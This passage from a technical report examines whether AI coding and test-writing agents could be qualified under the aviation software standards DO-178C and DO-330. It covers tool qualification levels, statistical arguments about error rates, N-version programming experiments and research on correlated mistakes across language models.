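| Its tests justify dropping another check, such as code review | 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| It edits source code and nobody verifies the edits | 1 | TQL-1 or TQL-2 | TQL-3 or TQL-4 |

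### What DO-330 asks, and where an AI model fits badly

DO-330 is meant to encourage the use of tools that are, in Pothon's words, "at least as dependable as the manual processes that they are replacing". It divides the qualification work between the tool's developer and its user. At TQL-5, the user does nearly all of this work and needs no data from the developer. An applicant could therefore attempt TQL-5 for a commercial AI model without help from the company that trained it.

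At TQL-5, the user must state what the tool is for, write its operational requirements, install it, and show that it meets those requirements in the environment where engineers will use it. The user must also validate the tool by checking that the requirements are complete enough for the credit claimed and that the tool's behaviour meets the project's needs. In addition, the user must analyse known problems and keep the tool under configuration control. TQL-4 adds a full description of the tool's functions, more detail about its architecture, and verification that the tool matches the description. These tasks are routine for a coding-standards checker, but most are difficult for an AI model.

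#### Operational requirements

A checker's operational requirement might be "report every function with more than one exit point", and an engineer can tell in seconds whether the checker meets it. The testing agent's equivalent would be something like "for each low-level requirement, produce test cases whose expected results follow from the requirement". To verify that the agent has done this, someone has to work out what follows from each requirement, which is the judgement the agent was supposed to replace. The applicant can do this for a sample but cannot write the judgement down as a rule, because if it could, a conventional program would be enough.

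At TQL-4 the problem is worse, because the description must cover every function of the tool and not only those the applicant uses. A general-purpose AI model has many unrelated functions, such as writing poems, and nobody has a complete list of them. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that the behaviour of systems that learn from data may be hard to describe fully through a flow of requirements, and that it cannot be separated from the data and the learning process that produced it.

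The highest qualification levels would also require structural coverage of the tool's own code. For an AI model, a handful of tests would exercise most of that code, because much the same arithmetic runs every time the model produces a word. Those tests would reveal almost nothing about what the model had learned.

#### Repeatable output

*AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the avionics operating system maker Wind River, argues that AI results are probabilistic approximations and do not really fit the predictability that qualification expects. It concludes that engineers need a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

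Randomness may not prevent a testing agent from being qualified as a tool. DO-178B restricted qualification to deterministic tools, meaning tools that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. But in Order 8110.49, written for that edition, the FAA interpreted "deterministic" loosely enough to let output vary as long as every possible variant was correct, except for tools that affect the program installed in the aircraft. A testing agent does not affect that program, and two different sets of correct tests would both be acceptable. An applicant who runs the model on its own hardware can also remove most of the variation by fixing the settings and the random seed.

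Predictable behavior across similar inputs is harder to achieve than repeatable output for identical ones. An engineer who has seen a coding-standard checker flag one function with two exits can be confident that it will flag the next. An AI model may derive the right tests for a landing gear requirement but fail to do so for a flap requirement with the same logic and slightly different wording, and it may fail in the same way every time it is given that requirement.

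#### Fixed versions

An applicant may reuse a qualified tool if it is the same version, at the same or a lower TQL, with the same operational requirements and environment. If the tool has changed, the applicant must analyse the impact and repeat any verification the change affects. For conventional software, an engineer can compare the two versions and may find that only the report formatting changed. Engineers have no comparable way to show that retraining a model affected only part of its behaviour, so a new version would probably mean repeating the whole evaluation.

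AI developers replace their models every few months and eventually withdraw the old ones, while an aircraft type can stay in production for decades. An applicant can avoid losing access to a model by choosing one with downloadable weights and archiving it. The agent's instructions, its access to files, and the software that feeds it one requirement at a time also influence the tests. They therefore belong under configuration control with the model, and even a one-line edit to the instructions creates a new version of the tool.

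A tool's qualification doesn't automatically transfer from one project to another, even if the tool hasn't changed. Applicants qualify a tool for a specific system and must declare it in that project's Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, though they can reuse much of the earlier evidence.

#### Known failure modes

At every TQL, the applicant must analyse how the tool's known problems affect the operational requirements. Vendors of test tools keep lists of these problems. For example, a vendor might report that version 4.2 miscounts decisions inside macros, so users can avoid macros. AI developers publish test scores and general warnings that a model can make mistakes, but these warnings do not identify anything specific for the applicant to avoid.

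If a tool has its own detailed requirements, these should also identify its failure modes and define its response to each, so that it doesn't produce wrong output. A testing agent's characteristic failure is a plausible but wrong expected result. It is difficult to specify a response to this because the agent has no internal signal that reliably separates wrong results from right ones. DO-330 also allows applicants to define a general behaviour for abnormal input, without listing every failure, and write extra test cases for it. A useful behaviour for the testing agent would be to stop and ask whenever a requirement has more than one reasonable reading. An applicant could test this by giving the agent ambiguous sentences such as "the gear is not locked down" and counting how often it asks. This seems more promising to me than trying to list what an AI model gets wrong.

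### Testing a frozen model statistically

Someone who favours qualification can answer many of these objections by proposing to measure the agent's error rate. Engineers qualify conventional tools largely by testing them, and nobody proves a coverage analyser correct. An applicant could freeze the model, its settings and its instructions, then measure how often the agent is wrong on a large sample of requirements for which experts have agreed on the expected results. Under DO-330, a tool must be as dependable as the manual process, but human testers make mistakes too, and few companies know how many. A measured error rate might therefore be better evidence of the agent's dependability than anybody has for the engineers it would replace.

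This is a serious argument, and DO-330 contains a partial precedent. In one of the scenarios that Pothon describes for a qualified code generator, the applicant meets the objectives for low-level testing by verifying a representative set of input files, instead of testing each new program from scratch. The set works because engineers can divide the possible inputs into classes. Taft and colleagues describe a modelling language with over a hundred blocks, each with many variants. A "gain" block may multiply a number by a number, a vector or a matrix. An engineer can list all of these cases. Requirements written in English can't be listed this way, so the applicant would have to argue that future requirements will resemble the sample.

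Showing that an agent rarely makes mistakes also takes many graded examples. If it makes none on *n* independent examples, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true error rate *p* is the rate at which a run without errors would have a 5% chance of happening. This is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or about 3/*n*. A perfect score on 3,000 requirements therefore supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent misreads fewer than one in a thousand. In a program with 5,000 low-level requirements, that could still mean up to five misreadings on average. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 graded examples without an error, and experts would have to agree on the answer to each. The formula also assumes that errors are unrelated, but an agent that misunderstands "the gear" is likely to misunderstand it in every requirement that uses the phrase.

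The testing agent's error rate does not measure its independence from the coding agent. Suppose that each agent misreads one requirement in a hundred. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both misread the same requirement about once in 10,000, and even then they may misread it differently, so that a test fails. If their mistakes coincide completely, they make the same mistake once in a hundred. Over 5,000 requirements, that means an average of less than one undetected misreading in the first case and 50 in the second. An evaluation of the testing agent alone would give an error rate of 1% in both cases. To measure independence, the applicant would have to run both agents on the same requirements and count the errors they share.

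DO-330 also allows an applicant to build the case through service history, which is slower. Pothon suggests that an applicant could first qualify a tool at TQL-5 with limited credit and record its performance in use. If the records show that another verification activity never finds an error, the applicant may propose dropping that activity and qualifying the tool at TQL-4. For the testing agent, this would mean keeping the human review of its tests for a project or two and logging every correction. I would trust such a log more than a benchmark because it comes from real requirements. But an empty log could mean either that the agent made no mistakes or that the reviewers had stopped looking for them. The model may also be obsolete by the time the history is long enough.

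### What regulators have said about AI tools

In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA applies much the same logic as section 12.2 to AI-based tools that approved organisations use. Tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" might not need qualification. An organisation that relies on a tool's output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This supports treating the agents as tools and gives an applicant no grounds for calling them persons.

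EASA's use of the word "independently" may be stricter than DO-178C. At level C, the engineer who directs the testing agent can verify its tests alone, and that satisfies section 12.2. Under EASA's sentence, an authority could ask for somebody else to verify them. But the paper is a contribution to an international discussion and does not bind applicants, so the sentence is better evidence of what the agency thinks than of what it will require.

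EASA's formal rulemaking on AI has so far concentrated on uses other than writing code and tests. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07 of November 2025, contains what EASA calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal addresses AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them under their oversight (Level 2). These levels describe how a system relates to its end user, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller, so they don't easily fit an agent that writes tests in an engineering office. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reported that the framework covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative models for a later extension.

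120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog post on drone regulation, reports that the draft excludes AI verification tools that lack independent human checks. That exclusion would bear directly on the testing agent. It would be consistent with EASA's later paper, but a blog's paraphrase is weak evidence for the wording of a legal text.

The proposal is not yet law. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular fields of aviation. At the conference Ryan was covering, the finalists in an EASA competition included Xcert AI, a system that helps engineers work through certification requirements, so the agency is aware that AI is being used in engineering work.

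EASA (2026) also released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the agency's guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate without a person present. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of work for 2024 to 2027, alongside the rulemaking and the concept paper.

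In the United States, an applicant who follows the FAA's *AC 20-115D* handles tool qualification under section 12.2 of DO-178C and paragraph 10.c of the circular, so the same three criteria apply to an AI agent as to a code checker. In Europe, EASA also expects applicants to satisfy the objectives of DO-330 where they apply, and to submit the tool qualification data it calls for.

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983, a process standard for aeronautical products that contain AI. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on safety-critical uses of Linux, gave the end of 2026 as the planned publication date. A standard for AI inside the product would not automatically answer questions about AI that helps to build it. The presentation also mentions a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying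 AI tools. But ISO 22440 is a general functional safety standard, and an aviation applicant could not simply substitute it for DO-330.

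## How does aviation guard against the same mistake being made twice?

The applicant has to show that a single mistake is unlikely to end up in both the code and its tests, whether the authority treats the testing agent as a tool or as an engineer's drafting aid. This problem is older than AI programming. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs the finished versions side by side and chooses the output by vote. Voting works well only if the teams make different mistakes. Experiments showed that human programmers often make the same ones, and aviation authorities now expect applicants to identify what two supposedly independent items have in common.

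A tester who writes expected results does part of the job of a second programming team. This protects less than voting in one respect, because voting compares the versions on every input in flight, while a test checks only the inputs its author thought of. Some engineers in the 1980s proposed an arrangement even closer to the one with two AI agents. They would run two versions on huge numbers of test inputs and accept the output as correct wherever the versions agreed, so that nobody had to work out the right answers by hand. The idea may come back now that AI models have made extra versions easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with them.

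### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, statistically tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student's program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The specification had proved ambiguous in an earlier experiment, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before they began.

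The students worked alone and sent their questions by email. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program they had checked carefully. Each input represented an unusual radar event, and they estimated that a million of these could correspond to about twenty years of use.

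Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But there were 1,255 inputs on which more than one program failed, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Their counts also provide an estimate of how much a second author helps. An average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. Two versions picked at random failed together on about 13, so the second was right on roughly 98% of the inputs where the first was wrong. If failures had been independent, the two would have failed together on about 0.4 inputs. Assuming independence therefore underestimated joint failures by a factor of more than thirty, but a second author would still have exposed most failures.

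Individual pairs varied widely around that average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on every one of them. If the programmer who wrote version 20 had written tests for version 8 with the same understanding of the problem, the tests might have missed all of its failures.

Some of the shared faults were mathematical mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program had to use. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, looked for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults came from ambiguity in the specification. The phrase "lie on a straight line", for example, is unambiguous, unlike "not locked down".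 This suggests that better wording alone would not make two authors independent.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson offered several possible explanations. One is that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people go wrong in the same places. Another is that programmers make many individual slips, but compilers and testing remove these and leave the shared misconceptions. If the second explanation is right, it applies strongly to a coding agent that compiles, runs and corrects its own work before handing it over, because most of the slips that any tester would catch would already be gone.

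### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They argued that the programming had been casual, the acceptance testing inadequate and the problem too small, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They cited a six-version UCLA experiment in which 82 faults were removed before acceptance and only one pair of them was identical.

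Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but had never tested whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also thought the UCLA versions had little chance to differ, because the 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures. They were not surprised that the UCLA team found few identical faults, because the team had looked for faults partly by comparing the versions with one another, and a comparison cannot reveal a fault that both versions share.

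Their best evidence was a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly. The group had 20 programs written at four universities, ran them on 921,000 inputs, and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

Mark Joseph, another of the critics, complained that Knight and Leveson had counted a system failure whenever a majority of versions failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. This objection is weak for a voting system, which has stopped working if it has no majority. It deserves more weight for tests, because if the code and the expected result are wrong in different ways, the test fails and somebody investigates. But Knight and Leveson had also recounted the votes separately for each of the program's 241 true-or-false results, where two wrong answers must be the same, and the figures did not change. Most of the joint failures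 therefore seem to have been the kind that a test would miss.

The experiment used student programmers and programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs. There is reason to doubt that the factor of thirty would carry over to flight software, but the result still makes it harder to assume independence without evidence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify that assumption at the reliability life-critical software needs.

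The reply also discusses testing. In a study of eight versions, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. Knight and Leveson suggested that this was because errors that programmers are likely to make "are also likely to be made by those constructing test data", but they had not measured this.

### Why separate authors fail together

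Slightly earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled shared failure mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They considered all the programmers who might write a given program. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the share of their programs that fail on it. An easy input has a θ near zero, and an input on which half the programs fail has a θ of 0.5.

Now draw two programs at random. On a particular input, each fails with probability θ(*x*), and because the two authors worked separately, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

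P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term, E[θ]², is what independence would predict. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. Variance cannot be negative, so two separately developed programs do at best as well as independence predicts, and only if every input is equally difficult. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives an example from flight control. Landing in severe wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in calm air, so if one version has just failed, the aircraft is probably in a situation that is also difficult for the other.

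The table shows three cases with the same average failure rate.

| How difficulty is spread | One version fails | Both versions fail | Share of the first version's failures that the second also has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 0.5% of versions | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 0.5% |
| 1% of inputs each defeat half of all versions, and the rest defeat none | 0.5% | 0.25% | 50% |
| 0.5% of inputs defeat every version, and the rest defeat none | 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% |

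In the middle row, joint failure is 100 times as likely as it would be if the versions failed independently, even though no one copied anyone else's work. In the bottom row, a second version adds no protection.

The model separates independent authors from independent failures, though people often call both "independence". Authors who have no influence on each other can still write programs that fail together. DO-178C's rule that different people write the code and the low-level tests makes only the authors independent, and so does giving the testing agent a separate session. How much protection this gives depends on θ for the population that the authors come from, and two sessions of one AI model come from a much narrower population than two engineers do. If the AI model misreads any given sentence either nearly always or almost never, its sessions belong near the bottom row.

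Nobody can look up θ for a real project. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the model as essentially conceptual because its parameters are so hard to estimate. The model also gives an average over all the pairs that might have been drawn, and a particular pair can be much better or worse, as versions 8 and 20 were.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

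P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so versions written by two different methods can fail together less often than independent versions would. For example, if method A makes only one 1% of inputs difficult and method B makes only a different 1% difficult, versions from A and B never fail together. Littlewood and Miller showed that this is possible in theory, but an applicant who relied on it would have to show that the two methods lead to failures on different inputs.

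One argument for AI-written tests is that writing a general rule and working out a concrete case are different tasks, even for the same author. A programmer can write an expression for "the gear is not locked down" without picturing a locked nose wheel and two unlocked main wheels. A tester who has to fill in the expected result for that case may notice a problem the programmer missed. But both tasks start with reading the same requirement, so a misreading affects both.

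### Dissimilar software in the aircraft

DO-178C calls N-version programs "multiple-version dissimilar software" and makes their use optional. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that under the standard's 1992 edition, a company could offer diversity as an alternative to some standard assurance activities. The company had to demonstrate the specific benefit it claimed, and having two versions did not count as evidence by itself.

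Manufacturers have disagreed about whether diverse software is worth the effort. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control used two programs and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough. Airbus used diverse software again in the A320, A330 and A340, although their certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777. To keep two teams independent, Boeing would have had to restrict conversation between software and system engineers, and it valued that conversation as a defence against mistakes in the requirements.

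Boeing's reasoning also applies to the two AI agents. Isolating the testing agent is meant to keep it from copying the coding agent's interpretation, but it may also cut the testing agent off from the people who could tell it what "not locked down" means. It would be better to let the testing agent ask the requirement's author questions. The coding agent would receive an answer only as a correction to the requirement. Knight and Leveson did much the same, sending the answer to every programmer when a question revealed a general flaw in the specification.

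An applicant who can show that two items are independent may also be able to develop them to a lower level. Pothon summarizes the rule in ARP4754A, the previous edition of the industry's guidelines for developing aircraft systems. If a catastrophic failure would require errors in two independent items, the applicant may under certain conditions develop both to level B, or one to level A and the other to no lower than C. If the claim of independence were false, the same mistake could affect both items, and each would also have had less scrutiny than a single item would have received.

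### The four authorities' report on common-mode errors

Applicants and authorities have long argued about how much independence is enough. Experts from the Brazilian, European, US and Canadian authorities met between February 2022 and April 2025 to agree on an answer. The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft* sets out that answer, starting from the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. A development mistake can cause a failure, so the same mistake in two channels meant to back each other up can break the rule.

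The experts distinguish error minimization from error tolerance. Minimization means making mistakes less likely to remain in the finished design, and DO-178C is one of the documents used for this. Tolerance means designing the system so that any remaining mistake will not be catastrophic, for example through a monitor or a simpler backup. According to the report, both are necessary, and "one technique does not replace the other".

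ARP4761A, the companion guideline on safety assessment, lists four types of independence that match this division. Process independence, which includes independent verification under DO-178C, supports minimization. Functional independence (different functions with different requirements) and item development independence (separate development of the items themselves) both provide tolerance. Physical independence mostly concerns events such as a burst tyre. An applicant therefore could not use a well-designed backup channel to excuse weak tests, or excellent tests to justify omitting the backup.

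For each point where one mistake could defeat two channels, the experts want the applicant to state which sources of error the design covers and which it doesn't. Using a different compiler for each channel protects against a compiler fault, but not against an error in the source code or the requirements. Using different source code as well still leaves both channels exposed to errors in the requirements. The experts want differences that address a particular weakness, not items that are "different just for the sake of being different".

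The report concerns systems in large aircraft, not the authorship of tests, but its method is easy to apply there too. Tests that a second agent derives from low-level requirements guard against slips in the code and faults in the compiler, because neither affects the expected results. The tests guard against a misreading only if the second agent reads the requirement differently, and they don't guard against a wrong low-level requirement, whoever writes them. An applicant who set this out would at least focus the argument with the authority on misreadings, the uncertain case.

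Giving each agent a different version of the requirement, say a sentence for one and a table for the other, might prevent a misreading, but it wouldn't guard against an error in the requirement itself. The Certification Management Team rejects a similar approach. Citing ARP4754B, the current edition of the development guidelines, it says that textual, graphical and model formats of one requirement do not make two functions independent. If the requirement is wrong, it is wrong in every format. A table of wheel positions does leave much less room for interpretation than "the gear is not locked down". But somebody has to write the table, and if they misread the sentence, both agents will inherit the mistake.

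In the report's worked example about flaps, the experts accept two pieces of software as sufficiently independent because they perform different functions, run on different processors and went through separate DO-178C processes. According to a note, the applicant should also consider errors from "common development tools, libraries, models, etc". The report does not discuss AI authorship, and "models" there probably means design models, but an AI model that wrote both pieces of software would be a common development tool either way.

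### What makes two tools dissimilar

If the applicant presents the testing agent as a tool that checks the coding agent's output, the relevant text is a set of questions and answers in DO-330. For a qualified tool that verifies the output of an unqualified one, FAQ D.7 gives two ways of keeping a single error from affecting both, without ruling out others:

- **Separate development.** Different people develop the two tools in separate life cycles. They may work for the same organization, but showing that they worked independently may take more records than qualification normally requires.
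- **A different technical approach.** The checking tool reaches its answer by another route, as when someone solves an equation and then checks the solution with a different calculation.

Pothon adds that the tools cannot share components such as libraries. Two tools written in the same language may also be ruled out, because they could inherit the same fault from the compiler or interpreter.

Two sessions of one AI model clearly fail the test of separate development, because the same people trained the model and the sessions share all of its learned parameters. Two models from one family would usually do little better. The applicant could try to argue that the tests use a different technical approach, since working out an expected result resembles checking a solution by substituting it into an equation. The comparison fails because someone checking a solution already has the equation, whereas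 both agents have to derive theirs from an English sentence.

Pothon examined what an applicant would gain from truly dissimilar tools. For level A software, his analysis comes to the following:

| What the tool could do | One tool alone | Two dissimilar tools |
|---|---|---|
| Insert an error (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | Generator unqualified, with the second generator and a checker qualified together at TQL-5 |
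| Miss an error, and replace another process (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 for each |
| Miss an error (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 for one, and the other may stay unqualified |

Pothon warns that the apparently enormous gain for criterion 1 is hard to obtain. Showing that two generators produced equivalent code does not show that the code satisfies its requirements. The checking tool needs detailed requirements for every error it must detect, and these may be harder to write than the requirements for a generator. He concludes that dissimilar tools generally have very little benefit.

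He also rejects the idea that two tools at TQL-2 could replace one at TQL-1, even though two dissimilar level B software items can sometimes replace one at level A. The dissimilar programs both run in flight, so one can contain the other's error. Two tools contribute to a single program, and if an error gets past both of them, nothing in the tools can contain it.

At least one of the tools must be qualified in every row. Pothon argues that an unqualified tool whose output nobody verifies earns no credit, and that adding more such tools doesn't change this: "n x 0 = 0 for any n". A second unqualified tool may well catch errors, as Pothon acknowledges and as the 98% figure from Knight and Leveson's data suggests for people. But the authority has no evidence of how reliable either tool is or how often they fail together. When an unqualified agent's code passes all of an unqualified agent's tests,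 the result may be informative to the engineers but still earn no credit.

Pothon does know of an exception. Some projects have used two unqualified tools to compare files, such as new test results with old ones, and the authorities accepted this. Such tools are so widely used that qualifying one would add little confidence. A file comparison also has one right answer that anyone can check, so the exception offers little help to an agent that interprets requirements.

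When Pothon's topic came before the Forum for Aeronautical Software, members disagreed so much that consensus was hard to reach. The forum decided that the subject was beyond its scope, and the proposal was withdrawn. Pothon published the analysis in 2015 as his own view, noting that authorities may answer the question differently because the standards give no guidance. Since experts struggled to agree about two conventional code generators, an applicant with two AI agents should expect a long discussion.

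### Code and tests from one design model

The nearest precedent for the two agents comes from model-based development. Ansys (2024), which sells the SCADE modelling tools, describes a workflow in which one tool generates source code from a design model and another generates low-level tests from the same model. The code and tests share an origin, as they would with two agents of one family. Ansys says that certified projects already use the workflow and that it saves an estimated 30%. These are a vendor's claims, but they suggest that authorities do not reject code and tests solely because they share an origin.

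Engineers develop the design model from separate high-level requirements, and the model serves as the low-level requirements. DO-331, the supplement on model-based development, requires the applicant to verify the design model against those high-level requirements. Part of this is model coverage, which measures how much of the design model the tests from the high-level requirements exercise. For level A, as Ansys reads DO-331, those tests should achieve decision coverage of the design model, while the code still needs MC/DC. In the older SCADE workflow, engineers wrote by hand all the high-level tests needed to achieve MC/DC. In the newer one, they write only enough to achieve decision coverage, and the tool generates the remaining tests.

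Any mistake in the design model passes into both the generated code and the generated tests, but three safeguards make the workflow defensible. The modelling language has a formal definition, so the two tools don't have to interpret it as a reader interprets English. The code generator is qualified, and people write tests from high-level requirements outside the design model. Two AI agents working from English low-level requirements lack the first two safeguards, so an applicant who cited this workflow as precedent would be relying almost entirely on the tests from high-level requirements.

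The gear warning shows how much then depends on those tests. Suppose an engineer misreads the requirement and builds a design model that sounds the warning only when all three wheels are unlocked. A second engineer reads the requirement correctly and writes the high-level tests. If the design model treats the warning as one decision, two tests are enough for decision coverage. One has the aircraft on a low approach with no wheels locked, where the warning should sound, and the other has it not on a low approach, where the warning shouldn't sound. Both pass. The tool then generates the tests in which one wheel is locked, and takes their expected result, silence, from the faulty design model.

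A careful engineer would probably add a test with only the nose wheel locked, because the high-level requirement calls for a warning in that case too, but the coverage measure would not require the test. It would have under the older workflow, where doing MC/DC by hand means that a person writes down the expected result for each of those cases. For two AI agents, an applicant could restore this protection by having someone outside the pair write the high-level tests to the stricter measure, although DO-178C would not require an outsider.

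## Do AI models of one family make the same mistakes?

Whether two AI agents can check each other depends on how often they make the same mistake. In experiments, agents shared mistakes far more often than chance would predict. Two sessions of one model shared the most. Two models of one family shared fewer, and models from different developers usually shared only slightly fewer than models of one family. The experiments used exam questions, programming contests and a missile-defence exercise, so their figures indicate the size of the problem but don't predict the result for an avionics project.

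### Why models might share errors

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text and code, much of it from the public internet. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

Competing developers train their models on much of the same public material, including its mistakes. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) looked at code that exists in both a buggy and a corrected version. The models wrote the buggy version far more often than the corrected one, especially if their training data had contained only the bug. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that models' bugs often overlap with common human errors. It also found that different models, and even different sizes of one model, tend to produce different kinds of bug on the same task, so models with shared training data don't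 make all the same mistakes.

Earlier work cited in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that code from a model varies less than the code in its training data, and that later training on human ratings reduces that variety further. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) looked at models with an unusual architecture called Mamba and tentatively concluded that a different internal design may not do much to prevent shared mistakes.

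A developer can also train one model on another's output. This is a cheap way to make a small model from a large one, but the small model can inherit the large one's errors along with its knowledge. A company can also train its model on another company's, and outsiders may not know. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement linking the two models. Whatever the cause, an applicant who relied on the company names would have wrongly expected the models' errors to be independent.

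Even unrelated models can fail together, because some tasks are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee modelled this effect for human programmers. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree "too much" can change drastically depending on how an analyst accounts for difficulty. An applicant can count escaped faults without settling that question, since a shared misreading gets through verification whatever its cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. A different model may help if the problem comes from one AI developer's training, whereas a badly worded requirement needs rewriting.

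### What a new session changes

*On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests written after faulty code tend to copy its faults. A new session helps avoid this by hiding the coding agent's work from the testing agent, but both sessions use the same learned parameters.

The sessions can still differ, because a model normally picks each word at random from a range of likely ones. How much this helps depends on how often the model misreads a given sentence. If it does so in half of all sessions, a second session has a 50% chance of exposing the first one's mistake, but that chance falls to 5% if the model misreads the sentence in 95% of sessions.

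*On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 write small games five times each from carefully worded requirements, and some errors varied between runs while others recurred. On the card game Scopa, GPT-4o passed an average of 72.5% of the requirements with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so another run might well have met requirements that the last one failed. On Snake, each model had the same pass rate in all five runs, and both consistently failed some requirements, including ones about timed events, which a sixth run would probably have failed too.

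Engineers can make a model's choice of words more random by raising a setting called temperature. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write programs for three contest problems, varying the temperature where it was adjustable. On two of the problems, a second program from the same pool became more useful as the temperature rose. On the third, temperature made little difference because errors were so widespread. Higher temperatures also produced more broken programs. For one problem, the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 at the lowest setting to 1,964 at the highest.

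Rewording the instructions changes even less. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that 12 models wrote in response to a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Programs written under different instructions failed together almost as often as programs written under the same ones. However, asking for tests instead of code is a bigger change than switching between these three requests, so the result may understate what a separate testing role adds.

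### Shared errors on exam questions

Kim and colleagues compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right and three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger dataset of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

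This agreement was about two percentage points higher in the smaller dataset, and seven in the larger, when both models came from the same company. A shared architecture, which Kim and colleagues could identify only in the larger dataset, added another eight points. Models of one family therefore agree more often, but most of the agreement is also found between models of different families.

Unlike a model answering a multiple-choice question, an agent that writes a test's expected result has no list of options to choose from. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested a group of models on 79 science questions, with and without options. At least one model answered each question correctly when options were given, but without them every model failed on the same ten questions. Chen also gave 63 difficult programming problems to 18 models, and all 18 failed on the same five.

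### Multi-version experiments with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents instead of students. They gave the original missile-interceptor specification to five agent systems running 23 models, and asked each model for one program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

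More than half of those programs, 27, never failed. Yet at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. This comparison understates the overlap, because one poor program failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for most of the 115. Without that program, only about 31 joint failures would be expected under independence, while at least 419 of the 429 observed would remain.

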